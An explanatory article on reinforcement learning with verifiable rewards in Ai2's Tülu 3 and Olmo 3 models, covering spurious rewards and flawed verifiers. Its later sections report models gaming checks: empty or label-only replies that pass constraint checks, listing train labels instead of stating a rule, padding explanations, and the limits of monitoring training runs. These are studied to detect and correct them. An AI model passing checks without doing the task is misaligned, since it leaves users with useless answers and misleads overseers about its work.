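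Olmo 3, released in November 2025, brought long reasoning into Ai2's main line of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Think" version that reasons at length before answering and an "Instruct" version that answers directly. Both keep Tülu 3's order of SFT, DPO and RLVR. Each stage improved the Think model's results, and the paper reports that preference training also prepared the model for reinforcement learning.

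In Olmo 3, the RLVR stage covers coding and general chat as well as maths and instruction-following. The name does not quite fit chat, and Ettinger and colleagues describe some of the prompts as non-verifiable. Changes to the algorithm and the software made training four times as fast and allowed longer, more stable runs. Ai2 used these improvements to continue training the 32B model, which it released as Olmo 3.1 Think.

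Olmo 3.1 Think scored 96.2 on MATH and 80.6 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 49.2 and 4.6 for the 32B OLMo 2. Ai2 also changed the base model, the finetuning data and the length of the reasoning, so little of the improvement can be credited specifically to reinforcement learning.

Ai2 built a third version, RL-Zero, to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. It starts from the 7B base model and goes straight to RLVR, on prompts from which Ai2 removed overlaps with the base model's training data. For most open models, outsiders can't check for such overlaps because the developers don't publish the training data. Ettinger and colleagues warn that if a base model has already seen the test questions, a meaningless reward can work as well as a true one.

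### How much of the gain comes from the reward

That warning rests on an experiment that involved some of the same researchers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO several times, changing only the reward. One run rewarded correct answers. Another rewarded the answer that the model had given most often before GRPO, right or wrong. A third rewarded any answer inside a box, a fourth rewarded only specific wrong answers, and a fifth gave every answer a 50% chance of a reward. The table shows the gains on MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH, from a starting score of 49.4.

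| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Selected wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

A reward decided by coin toss gives no information about mathematics, so the model must already have been able to score above 49.4. Shao and colleagues found that one of its existing strengths was reasoning in Python code. Before training, the model wrote code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, much more often than answers that reasoned only in words. Training with nearly every reward raised the share of answers with code to about 90 percent or more. With correct rewards, the share later fell as reasoning in words improved, which suggests that these rewards also taught the model something.

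Random rewards can push the model in a particular direction even though an answer's advantage averages zero whatever it contains. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping. If a token has a probability of 0.9 and clipping limits the new probability to between 0.8 and 1.2 times that value, the lower limit is 0.72 and the upper limit is 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability. Clipping can therefore limit random decreases in the token's probability but not random increases, so likely tokens become likelier over many updates. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer helped on average, though individual runs varied widely.

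This effect would be weaker in Tülu 3.1. Clipping only matters once the policy differs from the version that generated the answers, and Tülu 3.1 made two updates per batch, compared with eight in the random-reward experiments. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set the clipping range so wide that neither limit could affect a token this likely.

Researchers still disagree about why spurious rewards help. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, describes contamination as a rival explanation. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Random rewards may have made Qwen more likely to recall what it had memorised. This would explain why most of the gain from spurious rewards disappeared on the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the models,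 while correct rewards kept a clear lead. But Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that spurious rewards can help even on uncontaminated data.

The low starting score also exaggerates the effect. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, notes that critics put the untrained model's accuracy at 64.3 percent, not 49.4. From that baseline, the coin toss adds 6.5 points and correct rewards add 14.2, more than twice as much. The paper's appendix supports the critics. When Shao and colleagues put meaningless Latin placeholder text in the prompt, the untrained model scored 68.8 percent, only two points below the model trained on coin tosses.

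The results on Llama models matter most for Tülu 3. Spurious rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models or made them worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found the same contrast between Qwen and Llama. Shao and colleagues also trained the finished Tülu 3 8B model further. Correct rewards improved its MATH score slightly and worked clearly better than random or format rewards.

This makes it unlikely that Tülu 3's maths gains would have appeared regardless of the reward used. Some of the gains may still come from tidier answers, because the format test rewarded only a box, not the layout that Tülu 3's own verifiers favour. *Spurious Rewards*, in its ICML 2026 version, recommends spurious-reward runs as a standard control. For Tülu 3, such a run would best start from the DPO model, before any RLVR.

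### New ability or likelier answers

Even if the reward has to be correct, it may only make the model more likely to give answers it could already find. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. This is ordinary accuracy when *k* is 1, but when *k* is in the hundreds it shows roughly which problems the model can solve at all.

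Average accuracy and the share of problems solved within many attempts can move in opposite directions. For example, a base model might solve one problem 30 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time. If training changes those rates to 90 percent and zero, average accuracy rises from 16 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only the first.

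In every model family they tried, Yue and colleagues found that the trained models did better with one attempt per question, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained counterpart with 128 attempts. In a run they tracked over time, accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, improved results at every number of attempts.

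With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K questions. Of 25 such questions that the base model got right at least once, 24 had at least one sound derivation. On AIME, 5 out of 6 questions did. These samples are small, but luck is a poor explanation for the pattern on GSM8K. The trend was the same in coding, where it is very hard to pass all the tests by guessing.

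I would not read this as a limit on reinforcement learning in general. -->

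## Tests of whether models pass the check without doing the task

The constraint checks are the loosest of Tülu 3's verifiers, so they are the first place to look for reward hacking.

### Empty replies in Tülu 3

Ai2 trained 8B models on constraint prompts alone, with values of β from 0.1 to 0.01. An appendix to *Tülu 3* shows sample replies from both ends of that range. At β = 0.01, the policy's replies had no meaningful content. Ai2 calls this overoptimization, in which training hard on a reward lowers overall quality while the reward holds or rises. A low KL penalty makes overoptimization easy, because a given gain in the pass rate offsets ten times as much KL divergence at β = 0.01 as at β = 0.1.

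The samples from β = 0.1, which Ai2 presents as free of overoptimization, vary in quality. All five prompts ask for the length of a pen and add a constraint. When the constraint bans three unusual words, the model gives a sensible 14 to 15.5 cm. When the model has to use the letter e 14 times, its answer includes a length and a claim that the letter appears 14 times, but the letter appears 15 times. When it has to write five paragraphs, it produces little more than the labels "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5" and never mentions a length.

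The released 8B model used β = 0.05, which lies between these settings. Ai2 did not report how often replies were empty, so the samples show that the failure happens but not how common it is in the released model. That model's AlpacaEval score rose by a point after RLVR, which suggests that it still handled ordinary requests well. But AlpacaEval could easily miss replies that become empty only when the user adds a constraint. The 70B model is probably at less risk, because its KL divergence stayed well below 1 throughout the run.

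### New constraints and unseen benchmarks

The table shows how RLVR changed scores on the benchmarks that Ai2 held back during development.

| Unseen benchmark | Skill | 8B, DPO → RLVR | 70B, DPO → RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Mathematics | Maths | 33.0 → 35.4 | 49.4 → 49.8 |
| IFEval-OOD | New constraints | 23.9 → 24.3 | 26.4 → 27.8 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 31.2 → 35.7 | 48.0 → 48.0 |
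| AGIEval | Reasoning | 61.8 → 59.3 | 75.0 → 75.0 |
| BigCodeBench | Coding | 9.5 → 7.4 | 23.0 → 21.6 |
| Average | | 31.9 → 32.4 | 44.4 → 44.4 |

The maths result helps address the doubt that gains on GSM8K and MATH came from practising those benchmarks' formats during training. DeepMind Mathematics uses a different prompt, without worked solutions, and requires its own answer format. RLVR still raised the 8B model's score on it by 2.4 points, compared with 1.7 on MATH. DPO had raised the model's MATH score by 10.5 points but its DeepMind Mathematics score by only 0.7, so RLVR's smaller gain on MATH seems to have carried over better.

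In the other rows, the 8B model gained 4.5 points on GPQA, although its RLVR data contained no science questions, and lost 2.5 on AGIEval. Its drop on BigCodeBench amounts to three problems out of 148. If scores can move this much on skills that RLVR did not train, the 2.4-point gain in maths could also be partly luck.

Ai2 built IFEval-OOD to find out whether models had learned to follow constraints in general or only the 25 types in IFEval. It has 52 new constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji or starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. The final 8B model scored 24.3 on it, compared with 82.4 on IFEval. Some of the new constraints are harder, but a gap this large probably also reflects overfitting to the familiar types. RLVR did little to widen the gap, which was 55 points after SFT, 57 after DPO and 58 after RLVR.

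A model that has overfitted may avoid commas perfectly and still fail when a user asks for emojis, whereas a model that hacks the reward meets the constraint but neglects the request. IFEval-OOD can detect only overfitting because it also uses a program to score responses. A row of paragraph labels, for example, would pass a check that counts paragraphs.

### Constraint training after Tülu 3

In 2025, Tülu 3 core contributor Valentina Pyatkin and colleagues released IFBench, a benchmark with a wider range of constraints, along with about 95,000 training prompts with one to five constraints each. Training on these prompts raised benchmark scores substantially, but the group also reported concerns about reward hacking. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's remedy as supplementing the verifier with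 a reward model trained on preferences.

In Tülu 3's GSM8K experiment, adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward made results worse. Checking the final number already gave the policy most of the feedback it needed. A constraint check does not evaluate the reply's content, so a preference score has more to add.

Yoon and colleagues used a program to check whether each reply on IFBench met its constraints, and had other language models rate from 1 to 10 how well it answered the request. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, scored 9.33 for its answer to one request. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00.

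The researchers then compared three Olmo 3 models before and after RLVR. After RLVR, all three models met more constraints but gave worse answers. Olmo 3's RLVR stage also included other tasks, so this comparison does not show whether the constraint prompts caused the decline.

Yoon and colleagues used only constraint rewards to train two sizes of Qwen3, each with and without extended reasoning, and Tülu 3's 8B DPO model. On average, the share of prompts for which the models met every constraint rose from 27.0 to 44.9 percent, while answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

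Some loss of quality may be unavoidable, since an awkward restriction makes it harder to explain something well. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had already met the constraints before training. In one case, the user asked the model to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. Before training, the model gave a decent short explanation that passed, but after training it answered only "config".

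These runs show that Tülu 3's DPO model can learn to pass the check without doing the task when it is optimized harder. They used a much weaker KL penalty than Tülu 3 and trained only on constraints, so they are not evidence that the released model does this to the same degree.

Yoon and colleagues propose a correction called CALIF, which uses the frozen starting model already kept for the KL penalty. Before training, this model writes one answer to the full prompt and another to the request without its constraints. CALIF then calculates each answer's per-token probability given the request alone. The two values normally form a range, with the constrained answer at the lower end.

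During training, an answer that meets at least one constraint earns a bonus of 0.1 if its own probability falls within the range. If its probability is below the range, it earns only the verifier's reward, and if it is above the range, it earns nothing. The word "config" is a very unlikely reply to a request for an explanation, so it would probably not earn the bonus. The bonus is small, but GRPO's rescaling can magnify it when most answers in the group pass.

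The upper limit exists because probability is also easy to exploit. When the researchers rewarded it directly, answers grew from an average of 485 tokens to 1,677 and filled with repeated phrases. The table shows this and other remedies on the smallest Qwen3 model, without extended reasoning.

| Training | Constraints met (%) | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 3.98 |
| Verifier reward, β = 0.001 | 41.4 | 2.16 |
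| Verifier reward, β = 0.05 | 23.0 | 3.98 |
| Verifier reward plus direct probability bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 |

On this model, a stronger KL penalty protected quality only by preventing nearly all the gain. CALIF kept about a third of the gain, and a little over two fifths across all five setups. It also improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons on benchmarks that grade replies against detailed criteria, compared with 14 for the verifier reward alone. Much of the extra gain from the verifier reward alone was therefore of little use to users.

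Yoon and colleagues also tried a bonus based on a larger language model's quality ratings. On Tülu 3's DPO model, this bonus produced slightly better answers than CALIF (5.43 against 5.23), but the answers met fewer constraints. The larger model used the same scoring instructions as the evaluation, which gave the bonus an advantage on quality. Even so, adding a quality score looks more promising for constraints than it did for GSM8K.

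### Listing cases instead of finding the rule

Models can also exploit checks on tasks with much more definite answers. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the trains' cars, labels every train as eastbound or westbound, and asks for a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Some models instead listed the label of each train, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound". A verifier that only checks the labels of the given trains accepts this list as well as a correct rule.

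The researchers detected these lists by renaming the trains and cars while leaving their colours and other properties alone, which breaks a list of the old names but not a rule about red cars. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed with the original names and failed with the new ones.

GPT-5 nano took the shortcut on 368 puzzles, GPT-5 mini on more than 80 at its highest reasoning effort, and GPT-5 on 4. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Mistral's Ministral models never did. This comparison is weak evidence for Helff and colleagues' conclusion that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR. OpenAI has not published how it trained the GPT models, so the researchers had to assume which ones were trained with RLVR, and the models differ in many other ways.

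Among the Olmo models, whose training is public, the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3 never took the shortcut, although both were trained with RLVR. Olmo 3.1 32B, which had a longer RLVR run, took it 13 times. RLVR evidently does not always produce the behaviour, but more of it may make the behaviour more likely.

Helff and colleagues' training experiment is much stronger evidence. They trained Olmo 3's 7B DPO model on the puzzles with Ai2's own RLVR code, in two runs that differed only in the verifier. With the ordinary verifier, the model's reward kept rising after about step 250, but the reward it would have earned under the renaming test levelled off. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. In the run that used the renaming test as the verifier, there was almost no gap.

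Changing the verifier is the best remedy where it is possible, because it removes the reward for the shortcut without restricting the policy. But few tasks have such a convenient test. For example, no simple renaming would show that the advice in a reply about ferns is empty.

### Whether training tolerates or amplifies verifier errors

Researchers disagree about how much verifier errors matter. Several studies found that RLVR works well despite random errors, which tend to average out over many answers. But a flawed verifier is usually wrong in the same way each time, so it keeps rewarding the same mistake.

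Zhang (2026, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*) examined errors of this kind in a widely used set of Python exercises. The original exercises have about three tests each, which some wrong programs pass, while an extended version has about 105 per exercise. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with each set of tests, using five random seeds and 400 steps per run, then scored the resulting models with the extended tests on exercises not used in training.

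The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but the model trained on the extended tests finished only 0.2 points ahead, and Zhang's statistical bound put the true difference below 0.75 points. Nearly half of the false positives were programs with real bugs, and most of the rest came from differences between the two sets of tests. Untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and the share of the reward that came from these programs did not grow during training.

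There is a theoretical reason to expect this. In the notation used for Tülu 3's objective, the policy that maximises it exactly is

π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(v(x, y)/β)

All answers that pass the check get the same reward v, so the ideal policy raises their probabilities by the same factor and lowers those of answers that fail. If the starting model writes a correct answer four times as often as a wrong one that also passes, the ideal policy does too.

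Real training takes many small steps rather than reaching this ideal policy directly. Because all prompts share the same network, each step for one prompt also changes the answers to others. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this effect in a tiny network that learned 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, their verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They kept the number of these errors constant but varied how many problems accepted the same wrong answer.

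Before training, about 13 percent of the accepted answers were wrong. When the check accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training cut this share to 2.5 percent, because rejections on the other 63 problems made each wrong answer less likely. When the check accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, there were no such rejections, and the share averaged 16 percent after training. Runs varied so widely that this rise could be chance, but with a learning rate three times higher, the share rose by 60 percentage points. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, it no longer mattered whether the problems shared a wrong answer.

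This could reconcile the conflicting results. Zhang's wrong programs were specific to individual exercises, while listing the trains works on all of Helff and colleagues' puzzles. An almost empty reply also satisfies many constraints, so amplification seems likely in constraint training. Li and colleagues offer the explanation only as a hypothesis, since they have not tested it on a full-sized language model. Zhang's runs were also short and used small models, which might have found more to exploit with longer training.

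In the same experiment, Li and colleagues compared two verifier repairs that removed the same number of errors. Removing the wrong answer that all problems shared left the model 8 points more accurate than removing the scattered ones, and 38 points more accurate at the higher learning rate. A stronger KL penalty again had a drawback. With scattered errors, raising β to 0.3 reduced accuracy from 98 to 82 percent, because it also prevented training from suppressing the wrong answers.

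Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that reward hacking in production reinforcement learning generalised to wider misbehaviour, so even a harmless-looking exploit in a training task is a possible safety problem. Verifier errors may not all have this effect. As Zhang points out, a buggy program that happens to pass weak tests can be an honest attempt, while MacDiarmid's result depended on behaviour that the model could recognise as cheating. Tülu 3's paragraph labels fall somewhere between these two cases, and Ai2's experiments did not test whether training on constraints changed the model's behaviour on other tasks.

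### What training records cannot reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that monitoring a training run, however closely, cannot in general detect reward hacking if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness. Suppose that every accepted answer is correct in one world, while some are wrong in another. If the verifier accepts the same answers in both, the policy receives the same rewards, and the prompts, answers, probabilities and gradients have the same distribution. A monitor that relies on these alone therefore cannot distinguish the two worlds.

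Even when some accepted answers are known to be wrong, the record is not guaranteed to show which ones. No adjustment based on the record is guaranteed to reduce wrong answers without also risking correct ones. This includes the KL penalty, because it uses only the policy's probabilities.

The proof assumes a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer. Tülu 3's GSM8K verifier sometimes rejects correct answers, but this does not help the monitor, since it only adds more possibilities that fit the same record. The most important assumption is that nobody supplies outside judgements of correctness. A person who reads "Paragraph 1" and sees that it says nothing about a pen violates this assumption.

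Developers can use such judgements before training starts. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and looked for ones that passed the weak tests but failed the extended ones. This check takes little compute and predicted well which exercises would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. It did not predict how much harm this would do, and there was very little harm in Zhang's runs.

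Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, also tried to predict the harm from flawed verifiers. Their models had to explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request, a task for which a program can work out exactly which reasons matter. Before training, the researchers measured how often each flawed verifier preferred the worse of two explanations.

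One verifier checked whether the reasons were enough to justify the decision but did not penalise irrelevant ones. It scored the worse explanation higher 21 percent of the time. Training against it taught the model to pad its explanations, in one case giving eight reasons when three were enough. The verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

Another verifier checked only the final decision, much as Tülu 3 checks only the final answer in maths. It was no better than chance at ranking explanations, yet it caused less padding. Nearly every answer soon received full reward, so the model had almost nothing left to learn from. A verifier's error rate therefore has to be considered together with whether it is too lenient and how soon its reward stops distinguishing between answers. The amount of damage also varied between setups, so these tests are better at warning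 of a type of failure than at predicting its severity.

During training, the most direct remedy is to audit a sample of accepted answers. Moya and colleagues then push the policy away from answers that fail the audit and towards those that pass. In their language-model experiment, this reversed a run in which reward had been rising while correctness fell. The correction must outweigh the verifier's reward for the errors, and someone must judge the sampled answers reliably.

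Finding out whether there is a problem takes much less work. If 5 percent of accepted replies were empty, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. A person could read 60 replies to Tülu 3's constraint prompts in an afternoon.
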